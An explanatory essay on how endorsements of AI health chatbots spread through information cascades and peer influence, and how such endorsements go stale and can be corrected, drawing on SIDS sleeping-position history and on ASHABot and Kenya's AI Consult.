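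Suppose a chatbot is right 88 percent of the time. A group of health workers have each tried it, and their estimates average 88 percent. Their opinion leader has seen an impressive demonstration and thinks it is right 98 percent of the time. In each round, each follower gives her own estimate a weight of 0.6 and the leader's 0.4. The leader gives her own estimate 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the followers' estimates.

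| Rounds of conversation | Leader's estimate | Followers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0 | 88.0 |
| 1 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| 3 | 96.3 | 95.0 |
| Many | 96.0 | 96.0 |

The leader's long-run influence, s, follows from the weights. A round of conversation doesn't change where the group will end up, so s must be the same before and after it. After one round, the leader's original opinion makes up 0.9 of her own estimate and 0.4 of each follower's. Therefore:

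s = 0.9s + 0.4(1 − s), which gives s = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

The followers share the remaining 0.2. The leader's influence is 0.8 whether she has 10 followers or 1,000. Her estimate was 10 points too high, and the group's consensus is 8 points too high. With 1,000 followers, a plain average of everyone's first estimates would have been almost exactly right.

A more open-minded leader would help only up to a point. If she replaced her estimate with the followers' average in every round, her influence would still be 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, because the followers would already have absorbed her first opinion. Her influence can approach zero only if the followers give her less weight.

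Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that, as a group grows, averaging brings its consensus as close to the truth as you like only if no single person's influence stays large. Suppose the followers divided their 0.4 weight among 20 leaders, each as stubborn as the first. Each leader's influence would be 0.04, so a 10-point error by one of them would move the consensus by only 0.4 points. But if all 20 had seen the same demonstration and thought the chatbot was right 98 percent of the time, the consensus would be 96 percent again.

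The model exaggerates by assuming that nobody gets new evidence after the start, so people keep averaging old opinions as if each repetition were new information. Real health workers keep using the chatbot and may notice its mistakes. How much this corrects their opinions depends on how visible the mistakes are, and many mistakes in medicine are hard to see.

### How sensible people copy a mistake

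Even people who don't average naively can go wrong together. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which people reasonably ignore their own evidence because of what others have done. Abhijit Banerjee, who later led the gossip experiments, published a similar model that year.

Suppose health workers decide one after another whether to use a chatbot that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each first tries it in private, and her trial gives the correct result 70 percent of the time. She sees what earlier workers chose but not how their trials went. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own trial's result.

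| Worker | Her own trial | Earlier trials she can infer | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekha | Good | None | Uses it |
| Sunita | Good | One good | Uses it |
| Kamla | Bad | Two good | Uses it |
| Geeta | Bad | Two good | Uses it |

Kamla's choice is sensible, since two good trials outweigh her bad one. But she would have chosen the same after a good trial, so Geeta learns nothing about the chatbot from Kamla's choice. Geeta is in the same position as Kamla was, and so is everyone after her. If 25 workers all end up using the chatbot, their choices provide only two trials' worth of evidence.

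Two good trials multiply the odds that the chatbot is good by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, only a little more than the 4.5 from one recommendation by the strict health worker described earlier. If 25 workers had each gone by her own trial and all had chosen the chatbot, the odds would have risen more than a billionfold. A villager who sees 25 health workers using a chatbot can't easily tell whether their choices rest on two trials or 25.

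A cascade in this example settles on the wrong choice about 16 percent of the time. The first two trials are both misleading with probability 0.09 and both correct with probability 0.49. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next two workers start again, so the chance of ending up wrong is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49). That is lower than one worker's 30 percent chance of error, but it doesn't fall as more workers join. If 25 workers tried the chatbot independently and then took a vote, the majority would have about a 2 percent chance of being wrong.

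The workers lose most of their evidence because they see each other's choices but not the reasons for them. If Kamla had mentioned that her trial went badly, Geeta would have counted two good trials and two bad ones, including her own, and turned the chatbot down. A colleague learns more from "I use it, but it got my question wrong" than from "I use it".

### Many people who ask the same AI

A mother who doubts Mani Devi's feeding advice might ask a second health worker. If both workers asked ASHABot, their endorsements of the advice come from the same source.

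*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the cascade model to cases like this. In the model, social media users judge in turn whether a news story is true. Each user has a private impression of the story and sees both an AI system's verdict and the judgements of earlier users. Suppose private impressions are right 70 percent of the time and the AI is right 80 percent of the time. The first user should follow the AI even if her own impression disagrees, because the AI's evidence is stronger. The second user then learns nothing about the first user's impression from her judgement, so he should follow the AI too. The same reasoning applies to every later user, so a thousand users can agree and their shared judgement will still be right only 80 percent of the time.

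This happens whenever the AI is at least as accurate as one person's impression. If it is less accurate, early users still act on their own impressions and can overturn a wrong verdict. Improving the AI can therefore make the crowd less accurate. In the model, an AI that is right 65 percent of the time leads the crowd to the correct judgement about 79 percent of the time, but one that is right 75 percent of the time does so only 75 percent of the time, because users no longer act on their own impressions.

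Real people don't defer to AI this completely. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment in which people judged news stories with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. On average, people gave the AI less weight than their own impression but as much weight as the judgements of three to six other people. Most never followed the AI on its verdict alone, but a minority gave it enough weight to do so immediately. In simulations, showing different users the predictions of different AI systems helped preserve the crowd's own information.

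Acemoglu and colleagues add to DeGroot's model an AI system that learns from the people it advises, averaging their beliefs and feeding the result back to them. If it updates quickly, it mostly learns from beliefs it has just shaped. They prove that beyond a certain speed, no way of weighting different people's views in the training data reliably improves the consensus across a range of plausible networks. Separate systems that each learn from people informed about a particular topic do better, because a mistake on one topic doesn't spread to the others. The researchers did not test these theoretical results on data.

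### A simulation of people who stop checking

In the models so far, people make a judgement only once. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 people over 100 rounds. In each round, every person faces a task and can do it alone, accept an AI system's answer unchecked, or check the answer first. Checking takes effort, but only people who check learn how good the answer was. Those who accept it unchecked get a vaguer and more flattering impression of its quality.

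There are two feedback loops. In the first, a person's experience with the AI changes how much they trust it, which changes how they use it next time. In the second, seeing neighbours accept answers unchecked makes doing so more attractive:

appeal of accepting unchecked = expected quality of the answer − effort + s × share of neighbours who did so last time

The number s is the strength of this social pressure. Biswas scores overreliance as 1 for each wrong answer a person accepts unchecked and 0.5 for each partly right one, averaged over all tasks.

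With a weak AI, hard tasks and no social pressure, overreliance was about 0.30. Sharing experiences made people's levels of trust more alike but hardly changed the average, even in networks with a few very well-connected people. Adding social pressure raised overreliance to about 0.51 in every type of network. As social pressure (s) rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of answers that people checked fell from 29 percent to 0.2 percent.

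This result differs from the example of the opinion leader with an influence of 0.8 because Biswas's simulated people mainly shared the results of using the AI. A well-connected person's results came from the same AI as everyone else's, so they were no more favourable to it on average. When people passed on their opinions instead, the best-connected ones did affect average trust. If they started out sceptical, average trust settled at 0.46 instead of 0.53 and overreliance fell slightly. If they started out trusting, average trust rose to 0.55. These effects are much smaller than in the DeGroot example, probably because everyone also kept learning from their own use.

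A simplified version of the equations predicts that checking could collapse suddenly once social pressure is strong enough, and that it might not recover if the pressure eased. In the full simulation, checking declined smoothly and ended at the same level whether people began with high or low trust. Biswas expects a real decline to be gradual too, which would make it harder to notice.

The simulation uses no human data. Biswas built the second loop into the model, so the simulation can show what would follow if people copied colleagues who don't check, but not whether people copy them or how strongly. The AI's quality and the network also stay fixed throughout.

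The same caution applies to the remedies Biswas tried. Letting people see when their neighbours checked an answer raised checking from 4 percent to 100 percent, while making checking easier raised it only to 12 percent. But Biswas made seeing others check more than three times as influential as seeing them skip it. When seeing others check had less influence, checking recovered only partly.

### What peers do to reliance on AI

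Colleagues seem to affect whether people try an AI tool. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines Microsoft's introduction of tools that write and edit software. When at least a quarter of the colleagues an engineer regularly exchanged code reviews with had recently used one of the tools, Copilot CLI, the engineer's odds of trying it were 54 percent higher than when none had. For example, if 20 percent of engineers with no recent users among these colleagues tried it, about 28 percent of those with at least a quarter would. Engineers who work together also tend to have similar jobs, so influence may not account for the whole difference, and the figure doesn't show whether they used the tool well.

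Fear of standing out may be one reason people copy their colleagues. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine being new at a consulting firm and consulting either an AI tool or a senior analyst about a report, with a result the client disliked. People expected to feel more regret if they had gone against the firm's usual practice. They also expected more regret after choosing the AI, but this difference was smaller where using AI was normal. Whether they had observed colleagues or a manager made no clear difference. The experiment measured imagined regret, not reliance, but it suggests how a habit could persist without anyone checking whether it works. The paper also cites a 2018 experiment in which seeing others use an AI system increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was.

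There is less evidence that peers help people use AI well. *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction* (Alsobay, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which some participants talked to one another or saw a summary of one another's decisions. On average, neither directly changed their trust in the algorithm. Both changed how much participants responded to feedback and explanations, but Alsobay detected no effect on how well they used the algorithm's advice.

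Second opinions can reduce overreliance on AI. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants who saw other people's judgements alongside an AI's followed the AI less often, especially when the others disagreed with it. These participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. A sceptical colleague may therefore have much the same effect as a general warning about AI.

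Advisers who agree with one another can also be AI systems. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made 50 predictions with advice from panels of AIs. Strong agreement within a panel led people to rely too much on its advice, and a single dissenting AI eased the pressure to conform. Larger panels brought no further gain.

### Collecting judgements before people talk

The usual remedy is to collect everyone's judgement before anyone hears the others'. Each health worker could put the same kinds of question to the chatbot, compare the answers with a reliable source, and send her results to a coordinator before the next staff meeting. The coordinator would weight all the results equally, including the opinion leader's. In the DeGroot example, the estimate with 10 followers would then be about 89 percent instead of 96, and with more followers it would come closer to the true 88. *Beyond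 AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements from people and AI also improves accuracy.

The workers must also make different mistakes. Twenty independent endorsements with a ratio h/f of just 1.1, about that of the health workers in Kano, would together multiply the odds by 6.7. But health workers who took the same course are likely to miss the same errors. If the errors in any two workers' scores have a correlation of r, the average of n scores is only as precise as this many independent ones:

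n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If health workers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 25 workers provide about as much information as three independent ones, and 1,000 workers provide as much as 3.3. Adding a doctor or a pharmacist, who would probably make different mistakes, could help more than adding hundreds of similar health workers. On questions that most of the workers get wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely, and more so as the group grows.

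Equal weighting also has a drawback when one person knows much more than the others. If the opinion leader had tested the chatbot on 500 questions and each follower on five, the group should listen mostly to her. The coordinator can allow for this by weighting each person's judgement by the number of questions they tested. Discussion afterwards is still useful, since one worker may have noticed a dangerous answer that an average would hide.

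Somebody then has to tell everyone the result, and gossips may be the best people to do it. But the Haryana gossips passed on a simple message about when to bring a child for a vaccine. A fair verdict on ASHABot would need more detail, for example that its typed answers are usually right, but it mishears some spoken questions and forwarded questions rarely get an answer. Neither gossip experiment tested whether neighbours keep qualifications like these when they pass a message on.

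## How endorsements are corrected when evidence or systems change

A fair verdict about a chatbot can go out of date when researchers learn something new or the operators change the chatbot. Somebody then has to tell everyone who heard the verdict. Correcting one piece of medical advice took decades. From the 1950s to the 1980s, many baby-care books told parents to lay babies on their fronts, which made the babies more likely to die.

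### Advice to lay babies on their fronts

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the unexpected death of a baby for which doctors can find no cause. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) compared the research on sleeping position with the advice in 83 books and pamphlets available in the UK between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s, nearly all the books and pamphlets favoured putting babies to sleep on their back or side. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of his popular *Baby and Child Care* and the front in the 1956 edition. In 1958 he argued that a baby on his back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of his head. Many authors repeated these arguments, and books kept recommending the front until 1988.

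Spock was right that sleeping on the back can flatten a baby's head. According to Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026), it doubles the risk of flat spots, which are usually harmless. His theory about choking was plausible but untested, and a study of 111 babies found no serious breathing trouble in those who spat up while lying on their backs.

An early warning had also come in 1944, when Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noted that two thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. A campaign against front sleeping followed. A year later the paediatrician Woolley covered babies' faces with blankets and with a rubber sheet, and found that their oxygen fell only under the rubber sheet. He rejected the suffocation theory and complained that it made parents feel guilty. His experiment had tested one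 explanation for the deaths, not whether front sleeping was dangerous, but the campaign soon ended.

By 1970, researchers in London and Northern Ireland had each compared babies who died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) with healthy babies. Nobody combined the two studies at the time. When Gilbert and colleagues later did, the odds of SIDS were 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 7.5. No further study of sleeping position came out until 1986, though several groups had collected the data. The UK government began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991, and the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against front sleeping in 1992.

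Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented over 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 in the rest of Europe, the United States and Australasia. They call the calculation crude. For England and Wales, they assumed that the death rate from 1974 would have been 0.6 per 1,000 births, the rate in the year after the campaign. This gives 11,000 extra deaths by 1991, or nearly 12 a week. The estimate attributes every death above that rate to the advice, and it depends on the assumption that parents in the 1970s would have responded as parents did in the 1990s.

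Two studies with such an uncertain result were weak evidence for reversing national advice, but the advice had no such studies behind it. The real benefits of sleeping on the front, such as longer sleep and a rounder head, were also small compared with a possible tripling of the risk of death.

### Why advisers did not see the harm

Suppose a doctor sees 100 newborns a year and tells every family to put the baby to sleep on its front. At the UK's 1989 rate of 2 deaths per 1,000 births, she should expect two deaths in ten years, but she has about a 14 percent chance of seeing none. At 0.6 per 1,000, she should expect fewer than one. If she does see two, she has no families who got different advice to compare with, just as a health worker who gives every child amoxicillin has no children who went without it.

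She would have needed to know how healthy babies slept. In a study in Avon, in south-west England, 93 percent of the babies who died between 1987 and 1989 usually slept on their fronts, compared with 58 percent of healthy babies of the same age. An American researcher, Bergman, had earlier found 85 percent of SIDS victims on their fronts and said that other babies were similar, but he reported no data on them. Gilbert and colleagues think his claim may have discouraged research.

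Other signs were also misleading. SIDS deaths rose as front sleeping spread, but SIDS had become an official cause of death in the UK only in 1971, so experts attributed the rise to doctors relabelling deaths they had previously blamed on breathing illnesses. In three studies, the staff who recommended the front position also chose the healthy babies or collected the data, which may have made that position look safer.

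The harm was also partly hidden because people who take health advice tend to be at lower risk for other reasons, which Gilbert and colleagues call the healthy adopter effect. Suppose front sleeping triples every baby's risk of death. One family in five is high-risk, and its baby is four times as likely to die as a low-risk baby sleeping in the same position. Ninety percent of low-risk families follow official advice, but only half of high-risk families do. If the official advice is front sleeping, babies on their fronts will die only 1.5 times as often as babies on their backs. If the advice changes to back sleeping, they will die 5.9 times as often.

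The real studies changed in the same direction. Front sleeping multiplied the odds of SIDS by 2.95 in studies before the advice changed and by 6.91 in later ones. Bereaved parents may also have misreported a position they had since learned was dangerous, which could produce a similar pattern.

This effect could make a recommended chatbot look better than it is. If the most conscientious health workers adopt it first, their patients may do better than other workers' patients even if the chatbot makes their care slightly worse.

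### How parents responded to the new advice

Parents changed quickly once they heard that it was dangerous for babies to sleep on their fronts. After local publicity in Avon, the share of healthy babies sleeping that way fell from 58 to 28 percent. In a study of three English regions, it was 3 percent by 1993 to 1995. UK deaths from SIDS fell from 2 per 1,000 births in 1989 to 0.5 in the decade after the campaign, according to the Lullaby Trust. *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) cautions that some of the later decline may reflect doctors recording deaths under other causes.

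Most of the delay therefore came before there was a correction to pass on. Researchers already had much of the data but were slow to compare, combine and publish it.

The new advice also needed correcting. The American Academy of Pediatrics at first accepted placing babies to sleep on their sides instead of their fronts, but withdrew that advice in 1996. In later pooled studies, the estimated risk of SIDS was 36 percent higher for babies sleeping on their sides than for those on their backs.

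The campaign also did not reach everyone permanently. In 2020, about 15 percent of the English babies who died of SIDS had gone to sleep on their fronts, about the same share as in the 1990s, although far fewer babies now sleep that way. The Lullaby Trust still answers parents whose own mothers tell them that the front was the recommended position. These grandmothers, who followed their doctors' advice and whose children survived, are now intermediaries for advice that doctors abandoned more than 30 years ago.

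### New versions under the same name

Each new study of babies' sleeping position between 1970 and 1990 could add to the earlier ones because babies did not change in that time. But a chatbot's operators can replace its language model overnight and keep its name, welcome message and WhatsApp number, so the results of earlier tests may no longer apply.

In 2024, for example, clinicians in the Kenyan clinics pressed a button when they wanted advice from the AI tool, AI Consult. The later trial used a redesigned version, which ReachMD calls AI Consult 2.0, that gave advice without being asked. Clinicians who had learned when the first version's advice was worth asking for would have had to learn when to follow advice they hadn't requested.

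How much of an old endorsement should a listener carry over? Suppose each update has a 30 percent chance of changing a chatbot so much that earlier verdicts are no longer evidence about it. The listener's starting probability that a chatbot is reliable is again 0.6. After k updates, it should be:

0.6 + (probability just after the verdict − 0.6) × 0.7^k

The table applies this to the strict health worker described earlier.

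| Updates since her verdict | Probability the chatbot is reliable if she recommended it | If she declined to recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

A listener who ignores five updates will trust a recommended chatbot 22 percentage points too much and a rejected one 37 points too little. If new models are generally better than old ones, the starting probability should rise over time, making the old warning even less accurate.

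An update can also improve a chatbot overall but make it much worse for one group of users. The model Meditron outscored Rwandan clinicians in English but was useless in Kinyarwanda. If the operators of a Kinyarwanda chatbot chose a new model by its English scores, they could adopt one that fails their users.

### Evidence about older models

Published studies can be out of date when they appear. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2024 study in which 36 doctors, nurses and community health extension workers in Lagos answered 15 questions about women's and newborns' health, each first without a chatbot and then with ChatGPT-3.5. Four clinicians rated the assisted answers higher on accuracy, safety and four other measures. The study was published on 5 November 2026, more than two and a half years later.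 The researchers list the model's age as a limitation and note that more advanced models already existed when they did the work.

A reader could reasonably guess that a newer model would help at least as much, though the study can't show what new mistakes that model might make. Older negative findings are more likely to mislead. In a 2025 journal article, for example, Shekar and colleagues classed 44 percent of GPT-3's medical answers as low in accuracy. A doctor who quoted that figure to warn patients about current chatbots would be citing a real study of a much weaker system.

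Findings about people may stay accurate longer than findings about models. In Lagos, the community health extension workers had the least clinical training and were the least likely to say they sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT. A better model wouldn't necessarily make them more critical, and if it made fewer mistakes, they would get less practice at noticing them.

A study can also test a part of the system that people use less often. Agweyu and colleagues' safety review of the Kenyan tool covered July to September 2024 and appeared in March 2026, eight months after the trial of the redesigned version ended. It examined only the tool's "comprehensive" advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians chose this option for 15 percent of their requests and a shorter summary for 61 percent. The rate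 of harmful advice the review found may not hold for the summaries or for the redesigned version.

### Losing confidence after a visible mistake

Users also revise their trust based on their own experience. Some Kenyan clinicians lost confidence in AI Consult because its answers didn't always suit their clinics. But the review panel judged that 99 percent of the responses it read followed local guidelines.

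A clinician notices at once when the AI recommends a drug that is not on the shelf. She is less likely to notice when it omits an important diagnosis, which was the second most common fault in the harmful responses. Her trust may therefore fall after an obvious mistake but not after a more dangerous one.

Some loss of trust is reasonable, since recommending an unavailable drug doesn't help the patient. But the mistake is mainly a reason to check the tool's drug recommendations against the clinic's stock. If she also stops asking it about diagnoses, she gives up that advice even though the mistake is weak evidence about its quality.

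Obong’o and colleagues found that clinicians' confidence in the tool mostly grew with time, despite some losses, and the share of visits in which they used it rose from 4 to 47 percent over eight months in 2024.

### ASHABot's questions for the nurses

When ASHABot forwarded a question it could not answer, it first asked several nurse supervisors whether they would take it. Those who agreed received the question in writing, along with the worker's recording if it was spoken. ASHABot then looked for an answer that at least three nurses supported. If it had too few replies or a tie, it asked more nurses. It sent the consensus answer to the worker. Doctors on the research team decided what to add to ASHABot's documents.

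Few questions got through all these steps. Ramjee and colleagues report that ASHABot sent the nurses 6,915 requests and they accepted 1,491. Each question drew 2.3 replies on average, fewer than the three it needed. A nurse took about 31 hours to reply. By the time a consensus arrived, the workers had usually found an answer elsewhere, and they often overlooked the one ASHABot sent. For urgent questions, they went to handbooks, the internet, nurses or doctors. One worker asked three times for a list of hospitals offering free treatment under a government scheme, then sent her patients to the two she knew.

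The nurses had little reason to take part. Nobody paid them for it, and some thought the questions too basic. Others feared that colleagues would judge them for not knowing, so they ignored questions they couldn't answer. The nurses couldn't ask the worker what she meant or see one another's replies. ASHABot sent the same thank-you message whether their answer was right, wrong or "I don't know".

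Paying the nurses and accepting two matching answers would probably have produced more and faster replies. These changes would not have corrected ASHABot's wrong answers, because it sent questions to the nurses only when it had no answer. The researchers had based ASHABot on a hospital chatbot that sent every answer to an expert for checking, but they dropped this step because the nurses were already overworked.

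The nurses could also have introduced errors. The supervisor who wrongly told a worker to keep giving iron tablets at night might have found two colleagues who agreed with her. The doctors' approval protected ASHABot's documents from such mistakes, but the worker who had asked would already have received the consensus answer.

### What error reports miss

An easier method is to let users report mistakes. The Kenyan clinicians could give each response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They rated 31 percent of responses, and 99.5 percent of the ratings were positive, leaving about 120 negative ratings out of 23,000. ASHABot asked users whether its answer was helpful after a fifth of its answers, and 96 percent of the replies were yes.

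These ratings can't be close to an error rate, given how much harmful advice the review panel found in Kenya, even allowing for the different samples. Users can report only the faults they recognise. They could easily see that the Kenyan tool's responses were too long, and when they reported this, the clinics added a summary option, which became the most popular option.

Error reports still give doctors useful cases to examine, including those where the user is wrong. The researchers heard about the disagreement over iron tablets in an interview. A report to the doctors behind ASHABot could have led them to correct both the worker and her supervisor.

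### Testing again after an update

Deliberate testing found more of ASHABot's faults. Before the trial, staff collected 197 questions that health workers often asked, and ASHABot could not answer 76 of them. The researchers added documents on those topics and repeated the process twice. In the later test by field staff, three of the nine wrong answers came from inconsistencies, for example about doses, in government-approved documents. Doctors supplied the right answers, and the researchers instructed ASHABot to prioritize recent corrections.

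The operators could keep such a set of questions and test every new version on it. They would learn most from the answers that changed. Suppose doctors have graded 300 answers from the old version. The new version gets 12 questions wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 3 of the old one's mistakes. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4 times in 100. The operators would have good reason to delay the update, even though the overall error rate rose by only 3 percentage points.

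In the Kenyan review, the AI's advice cost about half a US cent per consultation, so running 1,000 test questions would cost around $5. Most of the expense would be doctors' time, because a new model rewords nearly every answer and they would have to judge which differences matter. The set should include spoken questions in local dialects, and the operators should replace some questions regularly so they don't end up tuning the chatbot to the test.

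Agweyu and colleagues argue that health systems should monitor AI tools throughout their use, as they monitor new drugs, because companies often update the models. They add that without a legal requirement, it is unclear why developers would accept the extra work.

### Dating and withdrawing an endorsement

An endorsement is easier to correct if it includes what was tested and when. A health programme could tell its workers: "In spring 2024 our staff asked ASHABot 374 questions, and about 3 percent of its answers were wrong. ASHABot was running GPT-4 at the time. It sometimes mishears spoken questions." A worker who learned that the operators had replaced GPT-4 would know that the error rate might no longer apply.

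A date on an endorsement does little by itself to show whether the endorsement still holds. The 1956 edition of Spock's book had a date, but a parent who read it in 1970 could not tell from the date that two studies now contradicted the book. The health programme would have to announce each update to the chatbot and say whether it had repeated the test. It could also set an expiry date for its endorsement, after which workers should go back to checking important answers until they hear the new results. If the chatbot is better than the local alternatives, an expiry date that comes too soon will send people back to worse advice.

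When the programme finds a wrong answer, it must also tell the people who received that answer. ASHABot's records show which worker asked each question, so the operators could write to her directly. But some workers already avoided sensitive questions because they thought somebody was watching. One did not ask about domestic violence for fear that others could trace the question to her. Using the records to send corrections might confirm these fears.

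The programme could instead send every correction to every worker, much as the Back to Sleep campaign addressed all parents. This would also reach the 16 or 17 colleagues who heard one worker play an answer aloud and who are not in the records. But workers would receive many corrections to answers they had never heard and might stop reading them, so the programme would have to send them only for mistakes that could hurt someone. Each worker would then have to remember which families she had advised, go back to them and admit she had told them something wrong.
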